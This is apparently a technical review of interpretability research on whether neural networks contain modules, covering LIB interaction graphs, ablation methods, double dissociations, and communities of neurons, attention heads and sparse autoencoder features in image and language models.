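In one of these networks, the researchers noticed a path of strong edges from the pixels to the output, with one feature in each layer, and every feature on it distinguishes animals from vehicles. The researchers measured how well each feature does this by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen animal gets a higher value than a randomly chosen vehicle (or the reverse, depending on the feature's sign). The last feature on the path scored 0.932, almost as high as the 0.946 they got by adding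 the network's output probabilities for each category. Across the five networks, LIB concentrated the distinction in a single direction, while principal components spread it over several.

The true category explained only 54% of this feature's variance. The rest could be noise, or the feature could have a second function. To find out, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the feature's value on each image with its average for the image's true category. This raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%.

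This intervention gives the network part of the answer, so some improvement is unsurprising if the feature has the proposed meaning. The network's summed probabilities favoured the right category on 88.2% of images, and nearly all its correct answers should be among these, so it is right on about 47.6/88.2 = 54% of them. If it did equally well on the other images once it had the right category, its overall accuracy would be about 54%, which is close to the observed value. The direction does seem to control whether the network answers with an animal or a vehicle.

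This does not show that the path is a module. If it were, removing it should make the network confuse animals with vehicles but still tell cats from dogs, and removing other features should do the reverse. The paper does not report either experiment or any communities for these networks.

The LIB construction may also have helped create the path. In a linear network, it produces parallel chains with no edges between them, regardless of what the network has learned. These classifiers are only slightly more accurate than a linear method. If they also compute almost linearly, one would expect a strong chain from input to output even if different parts of the network do not have different functions.

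### GPT-2 small and TinyStories-1M

Bushnaq and colleagues found no evidence of modularity in the LIB graph of either language model, GPT-2 small or the smaller TinyStories-1M. TinyStories-1M was trained on simple children's stories and has 8 layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream.

Most of the features were hard to interpret. In the middle of GPT-2, position in the text explained about 97% of the variance of the first four features. One marked the first token, and another grew steadily with position. Feature 105 seemed to respond to the beginnings of surnames and brand names, but with exceptions. Feature 109 was highest on the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and on some surnames with an H, but this pattern did not explain its intermediate values. Other randomly chosen features had no clear meaning.

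The researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the interactions in GPT-2's attention and MLP layers while increasing the loss by less than 0.1. Such a sparse graph can still be evenly connected, without separate modules. Between two sets of 768 features, each feature would keep 38 to 154 edges on average. Principal components allowed almost as many removals, so LIB contributed little. In TinyStories-1M, LIB gave sparser interactions than principal components in every attention and MLP layer, but still no recognisable modules.

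The negative result is less informative because the paper does not report how many communities the algorithm found in the language models or how their scores compared with those of random graphs. The researchers could also have missed a community with its own function, since the features had no reliable labels. They could have checked for such communities without labels by ablating each one and looking for a specific loss of ability.

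### Explanations that the experiments make less likely

In the discussion of Bushnaq and colleagues' post, a reader raised the possibility that the gradients missed important interactions. An attention head uses a softmax function to turn its scores into shares of attention. When one position gets nearly all the attention, small changes to the scores have almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero. According to the reply, computing gradients along the whole path from a baseline gave similar results.

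Bushnaq and colleagues also tried an earlier version of LIB, the global interaction basis, which chooses directions by their effect on the final layer instead of the next one. The two gave similar graphs for modular addition and TinyStories-1M, which is some evidence against the possibility that LIB chose the wrong directions by using only the effect on the next layer. In one addition network, 131 edges across the attention layer and 82 across the MLP were enough for 99.9% accuracy with the global version, compared with 133 and 82 with LIB.

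The effect of the amount of data is harder to rule out. The researchers computed the Jacobians on only 500 sequences for GPT-2 but 50,000 for TinyStories-1M, which may be why LIB did better on TinyStories-1M. They decided against a larger run on GPT-2 because they thought the graph would still be too dense for a detailed analysis of modules, even if the run allowed them to remove 90% of the interactions instead of 80%.

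### Hubs and the clustering method

Some nodes in the GPT-2 graph connect to almost everything. The first two position features have strong edges to most features after an attention layer, which makes sense because attention often depends on position. Every feature also has an edge to the variance node in layer norm. The strongest of these edges comes from the feature that marks the first token, where GPT-2's activations are unusually large.

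Such hubs can link unrelated groups, but in the attention layers they account for few of the edges. Two features with 768 edges each have 1,536 in total, or 1% to 5% of the edges that remain after pruning. Bushnaq and colleagues also take logarithms, which makes the strength of the hubs' edges matter less. In the layer-norm layers, about half of all edges lead to or from the variance node, so the effect could be larger there. Deleting the hubs and rerunning the Leiden algorithm would be a simple test, but the paper does not report one.

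The clustering method is a more plausible cause, since it often failed on the addition networks. All five solve the task perfectly, and if they all use separate waves, each should contain groups that a good method would find. The modularity score has several known problems with layered graphs, and the logarithms make it sensitive to the choice of cutoff. Better clustering might improve the results for modular addition. But for the language models, it would still have to work with features that nobody can interpret and dozens of edges per feature.

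### More features than dimensions

Bushnaq and colleagues think the likeliest reason is that language models represent more features than a layer has dimensions, which LIB cannot do.

A small example shows how this would hide modules. Suppose a layer has two dimensions but represents three features, as directions 120 degrees apart, and only one feature is active at a time. Three ReLU neurons in the next layer each read one of these directions. When the first feature has a value of 1, the first neuron's input is 1 and the other two get −0.5, so only the first neuron fires. The same holds for the other two features, so the three mechanisms are separate. But a graph with two nodes for the layer can't show them as separate. At most two of the neurons can each depend on a single node, and the third must have edges to both, which connects all three mechanisms. With thousands of features in 768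 dimensions, most nodes would have edges to many unrelated mechanisms.

This fits the results. An addition network needs at most about two features per frequency in each layer, far fewer than its 128 dimensions, while a language model has to represent a huge number of things. But the networks also differ in size, in layer norm and in how well researchers understand them, so the comparison doesn't show that superposition is the cause.

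A larger dictionary of features might not solve the problem by itself. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that methods that analyse each layer's activations in isolation tend to find patterns in the activations, not the variables the model computes with. For example, a layer might represent squares and circles that are each either red or blue. If one part of the model uses colour and another uses shape, a graph with nodes for "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" has two communities. But if the nodes are "red square", "red circle" and so on, each has edges to both parts, and the communities disappear.

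This criticism applies less to LIB than to an ordinary sparse autoencoder, because LIB also uses gradients. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* includes combining the principal components of activations and gradients in its list of techniques that use more of the model's structure. But its discussion section expresses doubt that such techniques are sufficient in their current form.

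Bushnaq goes further in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a collection of short posts, and argues that no single set of features may suit the whole model. For example, a model might represent 1,000 animals in 50 dimensions, each of which stands for an attribute such as size or furriness. One circuit stores facts about elephants and reads the elephant direction. Another reads the size direction, which the model also uses for houses and economies. The size circuit has a thousand small edges if the nodes are animals, and the elephant circuit has fifty if they are attributes. Including both kinds of node doesn't help, because each set already adds up to the full activation. The contributions of both must therefore be halved, and every circuit then has edges to both animals and attributes.

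Some readers objected that an elephant made up entirely of attributes is not a separate feature, and that the attributes are the real units. Bushnaq replied that a circuit tuned to the elephant direction would be very hard to recognise in a graph of attributes. The example is hypothetical, and Bushnaq is guessing that such cases are common in language models. If they are, some modules will look tangled in any graph whose nodes come from splitting up activations.

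Bushnaq therefore suggests first dividing the weights into simple circuits, then reading off the features from the directions these circuits use. A comment on *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, a method of this kind, gives as a further reason that a layer can represent more variables than it has dimensions, but a network cannot have more circuits than weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* has since drawn graphs of such weight components. Finding out whether these components form clearer communities than LIB features would require a separate test.

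### No modules to find

The language models may also have no modules of the expected kind. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge in their paper on degeneracy that their argument for modularity could fail if real networks have no modular solutions with low loss. A general model of language might need so much exchange between its parts that any division into modules would make it perform worse.

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) computes modularity scores for interaction graphs of attention heads in several Qwen3 models, and takes the score as a sign of whether the heads form more separate functional communities. But the score measures only how the edges are distributed, so it cannot distinguish a model with few modules from one whose modules cut across its heads.

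Saha and colleagues provide the best evidence that modules can exist in directions when no grouping of neurons reveals them. In their recurrent tanh networks, ablating directions separated two tasks that ablating neurons could not. Their evidence for language models is weaker. They took one late layer, averaged its activations over all tokens, and trained a change of coordinates on pairs of sentences that shared either their meaning or their grammar. They then checked whether a sentence's nearest neighbours were paraphrases in one set of directions and sentences with the same grammar in the other. This tests whether two kinds of information can be separated within a layer, but modules in an interaction graph would also have to stay separate from one layer to the next.

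## Ablation tests on communities of neurons

Whether a community is a module depends on what the network can no longer do when it is removed. Bushnaq and colleagues did not ablate their LIB communities, but other researchers have removed groups of neurons, weights and attention heads from many networks. Most of these experiments show that the removed group matters, but only a few show that it has a separate function.

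### What a test must show

Suppose a network performs two tasks, and a clustering algorithm finds communities A and B. If each community is a module for one task, ablation should give accuracies like these:

| Removed | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 95% |
| Community A | 20% | 94% |
| Community B | 93% | 25% |
| Random group of the same size | 91% | 92% |

This pattern is a double dissociation. The random group shows that the damage depends on which neurons are missing, not just on how many.

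If removing A had lowered both accuracies to 20%, A would be important but might have no function of its own. It could carry a signal that every computation needs, such as the position in the text.

Even if removing A harms only task 1, this does not show that task 1 relies on A more than task 2 does. Task 1 may be harder, so that any damage affects it first. Removing A might then lower performance on task 1 to 60% and leave task 2 at 94%, although both tasks use A equally. The result for B rules this out, because removing B harms task 2 first, which would not happen if task 1 were always more fragile.

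### Zero, mean and resample ablation

The result can also depend on the values that replace the ablated activations. Suppose a neuron has activations of 8, 10 and 12 on three inputs, and the next neuron takes this activation z and computes ReLU(z − 5), which gives 3, 5 and 7.

- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, so the next neuron's output is always 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to 10, so the output is always 5.
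- Resample ablation uses the activation from another, randomly chosen input, so the output is 3, 5 or 7 but has nothing to do with the current input.

Zero ablation removes a neuron's constant contribution along with the part that varies with the input. If a neuron's activation never falls below 8, for example, later layers never received a 0 from it during training. A community of such neurons could look essential even if it carried no information about the input.

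Mean ablation replaces a neuron's activation with its mean, which preserves the neuron's average contribution to the next layer, but the mean may be a value that never occurs. If a neuron's activation is 0 on half the inputs and 10 on the rest, its mean is 5. If a second neuron is 10 when the first is 0 and 0 when the first is 10, its mean is also 5, so ablating both makes them active at the same time, which never happens in the original network.

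With resampling, each activation is realistic because it comes from another input. Taking the whole community's activations from the same input also keeps them consistent with each other, though not with the rest of the network. For example, the community may represent French text while the other neurons are processing computer code. Resampling also inserts false information rather than only removing information. If a community determines which of two answers the network gives, removing its information should leave an accuracy of about 50%, but using activations from inputs with the opposite answer could lower it to 0%.

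Most of the experiments below use zero ablation, probably the harshest of the three methods. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, warns that a gentler method could reverse the paper's main comparison between models. A result that held for all three methods would be much stronger evidence, but studies rarely compare them.

### Backup components

A component can also seem useless because others take over when it is missing. Shilov and colleagues measured this in the six-neuron community that promotes words beginning with a vowel after "an". They removed all other MLP neurons in the six layers, apart from the four that are influential on many prompts, and tried all 64 combinations of the six. The table gives the mean KL divergence from the intact model's predictions on 100 prompts:

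| Community neurons kept | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Only the layer-14 neuron | 0.68 |
| The layer-14 and layer-5 neurons | 0.07 |
| All except those two | 0.65 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer-14 neuron can produce most of the community's effect alone, yet removing only that neuron changes almost nothing. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. By contrast, in a community that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

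Ablating a whole community solves the problem only if the community includes the backups. If a clustering algorithm put the name mover heads of GPT-2 small and their backups in different communities, ablating either community could seem harmless.

Removing more neurons can also do less damage. On prompts ending in "an", removing all the MLP neurons in those layers except the four gave a median KL divergence of 3.15, while removing only the six gave 4.99. Perhaps the remaining neurons push the prediction towards other words when the six are not there to counter them.

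### Clusters in image classifiers

In 2021, Hod and colleagues made the first large comparison between graph communities and random groups. They trained an MLP and a small convolutional network on handwritten digits, and a larger VGG-type convolutional network on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They also used existing networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection. In the convolutional networks, each node was a channel, meaning one filter that the network applies across the whole image.

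Hod and colleagues built a weight graph and a graph of squared Spearman correlations for each network. They used spectral clustering to divide each graph into 32 clusters for the ImageNet networks and 16 for the others. They then split each cluster by layer and ablated one part at a time. Using two summary measures, they compared each part with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

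To compute the Fisher statistic, each group is ranked by damage together with its 19 controls. The most damaging of the 20 gets a percentile p of 0.025, the next 0.075, and so on up to 0.975. The statistic is the average of −ln p over all groups. It is 0.98 if every rank is equally common and 3.69 if every group does more damage than all its controls. The logarithm gives extra weight to groups at the top. If half the groups did more damage than all their controls and the other half did less than all of theirs, the average percentile would be 0.5, as it would be by chance, but the Fisher statistic would be 1.86.

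The effect measure depends on the size of the damage. For each group it is

2x / (x + μ)

where x is the drop in accuracy from ablating the group and μ is the average drop from ablating its controls. It is 1 if the two are equal, 1.5 if the group does three times as much damage, and 0 if the group does none. Hod and colleagues averaged it over all groups.

The results for clustering the whole network at once were as follows:

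| Network | Activation graph: Fisher | Activation graph: effect | Weight graph: Fisher | Weight graph: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, digits | 1.46 | 0.88 | 2.13 | 1.12 |
| Convolutional, digits | 1.73 | 1.08 | 1.29 | 0.84 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.40 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.89 | 1.13 | 2.54 | 1.21 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.30 | 0.98 | 1.42 | 0.93 |

All the Fisher statistics are above 0.98, so the clusters included more highly damaging groups than chance would explain. But the effect measure for the MLP's activation graph was only 0.88, which means that some groups were unusually important but the typical group was not. In VGG-16 both measures were above chance, and an effect of 1.13 corresponds to roughly 30% more damage than in the controls. Activation graphs did no better than weight graphs, even though building them requires running the network on data.

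Variation in accuracy drops alone lowers the average effect measure, so a value slightly below 1 does not mean that the clusters matter less than random groups. For example, if half of all random groups lower accuracy by 2 points when ablated and the other half do nothing, the mean drop μ is 1. Clusters with the same mixture of drops would have effects of 1.33 and 0, which average 0.67.

Hod and colleagues measured how class-specific the damage was by the range of accuracy drops across classes. If ablating a group lowers accuracy most on sevens, by 30 points, and least on ones, by nothing, the range is 30. For the activation graphs, the Fisher statistic for this range lay between 0.63 and 1.03, so the damage was hardly ever more class-specific than that of random groups. The lowest value was for VGG-16, where the groups did more damage than random groups but spread it more evenly over the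 classes. The clearest exception was the weight graph of the CIFAR-10 network, with a Fisher statistic of 2.12 and an effect of 0.41, which suggests that a few groups were very class-specific and most were not.

A group of neurons may detect a feature that several classes share, such as fur or wheels, rather than a single class. Hod and colleagues therefore also used feature visualisation, which searches for the image that most strongly activates a whole group. A high score suggests that the neurons respond to related features. In the CIFAR-10 network, the activation graph did better than the weight graph, with a Fisher statistic of 2.34 versus 1.46 and an effect of 1.33 versus 0.87. In the other networks, the two kinds of graph had similar scores.

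This is weaker evidence than the lesions. The activation graph groups neurons whose activations rise and fall together, so it should be easier to find one image that excites all of them, whether or not they share a function.

Splitting the clusters by layer also limited the test. Hod and colleagues never ablated a whole cluster that spanned several layers, and they left out single-neuron groups. The "an" community in Llama has one neuron in each of six layers, so their method would have skipped all of it. They recommend the method for choosing which groups to study further, because it doesn't identify what a group does.

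### Starting from the task

Another approach is to choose the tasks first and then look for the parts of the network that perform them. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, did this without a graph. They froze a trained network and gave each weight a probability of being kept, initially 0.9. They trained these probabilities on one task, with a penalty that favoured removing weights. After training, they kept every weight with a probability above one half. The result is a binary mask, which can remove weights but not change their size.

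Masking weights instead of neurons can separate two computations that pass through the same neurons. Csordás and colleagues compare neurons to wires, which can carry different signals at different times. If two tasks use the same neurons but different weights, no grouping of neurons can separate the tasks.

In one experiment, networks received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output a + b and c + d, both modulo 100. Csordás and colleagues trained one mask for each sum, then inverted the masks to remove exactly the weights that a sum needed. Accuracy was as follows for a feedforward network and an LSTM, a common recurrent network:

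| Weights removed | Feedforward: a + b | Feedforward: c + d | LSTM: a + b | LSTM: c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those needed for a + b | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |
| Those needed for c + d | 92% | 21% | 99% | 2% |

This is a clear double dissociation, since guessing would be right 1% of the time. However, each sum had its own input and output neurons, so cutting the connections to the inputs a and b would be enough to ruin the first sum. The survival of the other sum is more informative, because it would have failed if the two had shared an adder in the middle of the network. The networks had learned addition twice, which Csordás and colleagues considered a failure of modularity because they wanted networks to reuse one module each time they compute the same function.

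They also trained networks to add or multiply two numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations and an extra signal to indicate which to perform. The masks for the two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the middle. When the feedforward network kept only the weights for addition, it tended to add even if the signal indicated multiplication. The LSTM tended to give invalid answers, so its two operations were probably more entangled.

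Csordás and colleagues trained masks on CIFAR-10 image classifiers, using nine of the ten classes for each mask and leaving the output layer unmasked. Accuracy fell sharply on the omitted class but only slightly on the others. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, for example, the network mistook aeroplanes for birds and ships, which also often have a blue background.

Hod and colleagues rarely found such class-specific damage, but they removed neurons, whereas the mask experiment removed individual weights and used class labels to guide the search. Because mask training can keep or remove each weight separately, it can also find a combination of weights that the intact network never uses as a unit. The masks therefore show that the weights can be separated by task, but not that the network's own interactions would reveal the separation.

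### Groups of active neurons in language models

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, used independent component analysis, a method borrowed from brain imaging, to find groups of neurons in three language models. The method models the recorded activity as a mixture of independent signals and estimates those signals. Liu and colleagues call the neurons that contribute most to a signal a functional network. Unlike communities from Louvain or Leiden, these networks can overlap. The "neurons" were the outputs of the MLP layers, 9,216 in GPT-2.

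Liu and colleagues masked the neurons of ten functional networks in versions of GPT-2 trained for eight language tasks. This removed less than 2% of the neurons but lowered the scores by 6 to 37 points. On the sentiment test SST-2, accuracy fell from 91.6% to 54.4%, little better than guessing between two answers. Masking a random 15% of neurons lowered SST-2 accuracy only to 90.8% and lowered no task's score by more than 4 points.

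The effect of masking a single group of neurons varied greatly when the model sorted news articles by topic, a task on which the intact model scored 86.1%. Masking one group of 36 neurons lowered accuracy to 57.5%. Masking one group of 15 lowered it to 67.5%, while masking another group of 15 lowered it only to 84.8%. Masking all ten groups lowered it to 55.6%, hardly worse than masking the most damaging group alone, so the groups' effects overlap, perhaps because the groups share neurons.

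The random control includes many neurons, but they are poorly matched to those in the functional networks. Most neurons in the functional networks are strongly active and in deep layers, so removing them disturbs the model more than removing average neurons does. A fairer control would use other strongly active neurons from the same layers.

In the two larger models, masking seems to have left the models unable to answer at all. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on SST-2 fell from 84.4% to 0%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Liu and colleagues report no random control for these models. They also do not report any functional network that one task needs and another does not, so their results show that the networks are important but not that they have separate functions.

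The reverse experiment, keeping only the functional networks, also worked in GPT-2. With signals split into 512 components, 1,357 neurons (15%) were enough for full accuracy on SST-2. But these neurons are a large share of the model and come from many groups, and the paper reports no comparison with a random set of the same size.

A later study, *FNF* (2026), uses functional networks of the same kind to identify which models belong to the same family. Its method relies on groups of neurons that recur in related models, and these groups could recur even if they had no function of their own.

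Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues came closer to testing a double dissociation in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025). They studied 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. To find units for theory of mind (the ability to reason about what others believe), they compared activations on stories about false beliefs with those on stories about outdated photographs. To find units for mathematics, they compared activations on hard and easy arithmetic problems.

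They then set the top 1% of units to zero. As controls, they used the 1% with the lowest activation and 15 random selections. Removing the top units did not do significantly more damage than both controls on any of six benchmarks. On a mathematics benchmark, removing the lowest units did significantly more damage than removing the top ones. The expected double dissociation did not appear either, because removing the mathematics units harmed performance on all three theory-of-mind benchmarks more than removing the theory-of-mind units did.

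The ablation method may explain part of this. If "lowest" included strongly negative activations, setting those units to zero would be a large change. The units were also coordinates of the residual stream, and the model's variables may lie along other directions in it. Jamaa and colleagues suggest using more varied stories and problems, and looking inside each block instead of only at its output.

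*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) tests whether ablating theory-of-mind units in 20 language models causes selective damage. It predicts that the ablation will impair theory of mind and pragmatics, the understanding of what speakers mean beyond their literal words, but spare basic linguistic ability. It concludes that theory of mind and pragmatics share some units. Its control uses the least active units, a choice that the results of Jamaa and colleagues call into question.

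### Communities of attention heads

Xu tested communities of attention heads in three models with about a billion active parameters. For 2,000 texts, Xu recorded how strongly each head focused on a single position and marked whether this was above the head's median. Xu then used a statistical model to predict each head's mark from all the other heads' marks, which gave an edge strength for every pair. Xu used known head types to choose the number of clusters and which community to test, so the search relied partly on prior knowledge.

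Each ablation had five random sets of heads as controls. The table gives the change in loss, where a positive number means worse predictions:

| Model and text | Heads | Community | Random sets (mean and standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 |
| Pythia 1B, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 |
| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 |
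| OLMoE-1B-7B, natural | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 |

Xu counts the first four as passes. However, the synthetic tests are weak evidence because the models could hardly do the task of continuing a repeated pattern. Before any ablation, OLMo was right only 1% of the time, and its loss of 9.47 was not far below the 10.8 expected from guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens.

On natural text, ablating the community, which lies in the first two layers, lowered OLMo's accuracy from 27.8% to 10.4%. Xu's general procedure draws controls from the whole model, and the paper describes controls from the same layers only for the synthetic tests. Part of the difference may therefore come from the importance of early layers.

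In Pythia, accuracy on natural text fell from 27.9% to 21.1%, but the loss rose by only 0.05. Xu emphasises that the correct token's logit, the score behind its probability, fell by 3.00, and concludes that later layers partly make up for the missing heads. But adding the same number to every logit changes no probability. Since the loss rose so little, the other logits must have fallen by nearly as much overall, so the drop in accuracy is better evidence of damage than the drop in the correct token's logit.

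OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks. On natural text, Xu found communities of attention heads that matched known head types only after grouping the texts by their routes through these blocks. In one group of texts, the communities as a whole matched the types better than random groupings of the texts would explain. Xu then removed one community from this group, in which only 2 of the 22 heads had a known type. The model's predictions improved, so the statistical evidence for the communities did not guarantee that the model benefited from this one. The improvement was even larger on texts with other routes.

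Five controls are also very few, since a community no different from a random set would still have a one-in-six chance of doing the most damage. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) used 20 random sets to test groups of 100 heads in a model that processes images and text, and 250 in a closer check of two cases. Some controls matched only the layers, while others also matched how much attention the heads paid to the image. One group did better than all 20 controls matched on both layers and attention, but not better than all those matched only on layers. Several groups did no better than typical random sets.

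Communities found in a weight graph can also pass an importance test. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports that ablating one community of GPT-2's heads removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from earlier text. The community contains all five known induction heads, which do this copying, so the result confirms that the clustering put them together. Ablating only those five would show whether the community's other heads contribute to copying.

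### Communities tested on millions of prompts

Shilov and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind, on ten million new prompts. They counted a community as explaining part of a prediction if it passed three ablations within the same layers:

1. Removing the community changes the prediction, with a KL divergence of at least 0.7.
2. Keeping it and removing the other MLP neurons, apart from those influential on many prompts, preserves the prediction, with a KL divergence of at most 0.2.
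3. Removing the community as well changes the prediction by at least 0.7.

The third ablation ensures that these layers matter at all. In layers that the prediction does not need, any group would pass the second.

Communities of at most 128 neurons passed in at least one layer on 10.3% of prompts. A single community passed for four or more layers together on 8.7% of prompts, and for twelve or more on 3.3%. Communities of at most 16 neurons passed in at least one layer on 6.7% of prompts.

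With thousands of communities and many possible sets of layers, some passes will happen by chance. As a control, the researchers shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, keeping each community's size and layers the same. In a smaller run, the real communities explained 9.9% of prompts and the shuffled ones explained 2.9%.

The choice of edges made a large difference in that run. When the researchers chose each prompt's most influential neurons by activation alone, the communities explained only 2.5% to 2.7% of prompts, slightly fewer than the shuffled communities did. Gradients alone gave 6.3%, and the product of activation and gradient gave the full 9.9%. So neurons that are strongly active together don't necessarily affect the prediction together.

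Most of the functions were narrow. A language model that classified the communities assigned 42% to common phrases such as "each other" and 20% to lowering the probability of a particular word. Only 3.7% involved retrieval or computation, including a community of 42 neurons for multiplication. Without this community, the model being studied completed the factorisation of 799 as 17 × 43 instead of 17 × 47. Shilov and colleagues caution that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

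Some communities are highly selective. Of the 20,339 prompts on which the full "an" community passed all three ablations, 99.7% ended in "an". But this count leaves out prompts on which removing the community did damage but keeping it was not enough, and prompts on which none of its neurons ranked among the five most influential in their layer. Showing a double dissociation would require removing the "an" and multiplication communities in turn and measuring the damage on both kinds of prompt.

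## Communities of sparse autoencoder and transcoder features in language models

Unlike a LIB graph, a graph of sparse features can have more nodes per layer than the layer has dimensions. If superposition hid the modules of GPT-2 in the LIB experiments, those modules might show up in a graph of sparse features. Researchers have grouped sparse features by where they fire and by the role they play, mostly without computing a modularity score.

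### Features that fire on the same words

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, studied Gemma 2 2B using ready-made SAEs with 16,384 features for the residual stream at each layer. Each graph covers one prompt. A typical prompt states the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, then stops where the model should name the capital of China. The graph takes four steps:

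1. In each layer, keep every feature that ranks among the five most active at any token.
2. Correlate the activations of features in adjacent layers across the tokens of the prompt. Draw an edge if the Pearson correlation is above 0.9.
3. Delete every feature that fires on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text, then every node without an edge.
4. Split the rest into connected components, which are sets of nodes linked by some path of edges.

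Taking connected components is the simplest form of community detection. The cut at 0.9 alone determines the communities, so the method needs no modularity score, null model or resolution parameter. But two groups of ten features with dozens of edges inside them and a single edge between them form one component, whereas maximising Q would separate them. Deleting common features makes such links less likely, although Deng and colleagues did it because features that fire everywhere are hard to interpret. The deleted features matter to the model, since ablating them in preliminary tests made its output incoherent.

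In a short prompt, two features can have a correlation above 0.9 without either influencing the other. For example, two features that fire only on the word "China" have a correlation of exactly 1. If one of them also fires equally strongly on a second word, the correlation drops to about 0.70 in a prompt of 32 tokens, and the graph has no edge between them. A component is therefore a chain of features that fire on the same few words in successive layers. This may be why 8 of the 10 country components start in the first layer, where the country's name enters the model. Components for relations such as "capital of" lie mostly in later layers.

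### Removing and replacing components

For most prompts, two or three components changed the prediction much more than the others when ablated. Deng and colleagues then chose by hand which component stood for the concept (such as China) and which for the relation (such as "capital of"). Published descriptions of the features were little help, since none of the descriptions for features in the Spain components mentioned Spain. For facts about countries, they picked the components whose removal changed the answer in the most meaningful way. For the word translation and verb transformation tasks, they had to merge several components.

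In the intact model, "Beijing" had a probability of 97%. Without the China component, the most likely answers were other capitals, including Madrid at 39% and Warsaw at 10%. Without the capital component, the most likely words included "China", "Beijing" and "Shanghai". Ablating the China component therefore removed the country but kept the kind of answer, while ablating the capital component did roughly the reverse. This resembles a double dissociation, but the researchers had selected components that produced such changes.

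They also steered the model by ablating one component and amplifying another. With the China component ablated and the Nigeria component amplified, a question about China's main language got the answer "English", Nigeria's official language. These questions were worded differently from the prompts used to find the components. The table shows how often the model gave the intended new answer:

| Component replaced | Country facts | Word translation | Verb transformation |
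|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

The rates are somewhat optimistic because Deng and colleagues chose the amplification strength that worked best on the same questions they used to measure the rates. For country concepts, success fell from 96% to 54% when they doubled that strength, and to 22% when they multiplied it by 2.5.

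Much of the effect also comes from single features. Using only the most influential feature of each concept and relation gave success rates of 83%, 83% and 75% on country facts, so the full components added 10 to 15 percentage points. The study did not compare the components with random groups of equally active features.

To test whether the components were specific, the researchers ablated those for one task and measured accuracy on all three. Within the same task, they left out questions that overlapped with the ablated components:

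| Components ablated | Country facts | Word translation | Verb transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Word translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Verb transformation | 73% | 64% | 63% |

Sparsity makes it easy for the country and translation components to look highly specific. A feature that fires only on "China" is already zero when the prompt is about a verb, so setting it to zero there changes nothing. Any group of rarely active features would tend to pass this ablation test. The test shows that different inputs activate different features, which is much weaker than showing that the model has separate mechanisms.

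Steering is a harder test because the concept and the relation are both active in the same prompt. Replacing China with Nigeria succeeds only if the model still processes "main language", and replacing the relation succeeds only if it still processes "China". The high success rates for both replacements therefore come close to a double dissociation for country facts, and to a lesser extent for translation. The results for the verb components show only that these components are important, since removing them damaged all three tasks and replacing the relation usually failed.

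In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied four tasks that depend on examples in the prompt. For each task, they selected the features that fired on at least 90% of the examples, rather than finding a group by clustering, and ablated them together. As a control, they ablated 20 random groups of the same size with similar frequency and strength of activation, which Deng and colleagues had not done.

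In one task, the model had to learn from examples which label goes with which trigger words. Ablating nine selected features lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating random groups left it at 93.6% on average. With a different SAE and a copying task, the gap was much smaller, with accuracy at 95.7% for the selected features and 98.3% for the random groups. These are well-controlled tests of the features' importance, but Hoang and colleagues tested each group only on its own task, and some groups shared features.

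### Lobes of features that occur together

*The Geometry of Concepts* looks for much larger groups. Li and colleagues ran 50,000 documents through a single SAE in layer 12 of the same model. They applied spectral clustering to the co-occurrence measures described earlier, such as the phi coefficient, and called the resulting groups "lobes", by analogy with the brain.

With two lobes, the features divided into roughly equal halves, one for code and mathematics and one for English text. With three, the English half split into one lobe for short messages and dialogue and another mainly for scientific papers. To label the lobes, the researchers ran another 10,000 documents through the model and recorded which lobe had the highest share of its features firing in each block of 256 tokens.

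They mainly asked whether features that occur together also have similar directions in activation space. First, they clustered the features again by the cosine similarity of their directions and measured how well these clusters matched the lobes. Second, they trained a logistic regression to predict a feature's lobe from its direction. As controls, they shuffled the cluster labels in the first test and replaced the directions with random ones in the second. The real results exceeded the controls by 954 and 74 standard deviations, respectively.

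With about 16,000 features, even a weak match can be many standard deviations from chance, so such numbers measure how certain the match is but not how close. Some of the match may also come from the SAE itself. An SAE activates a feature when the layer's activation points far enough in the direction that the feature detects, so features with similar directions tend to fire on the same inputs. Neither control removes this effect. Training an SAE on a model with random weights would show how much of the match depends on the model being trained.

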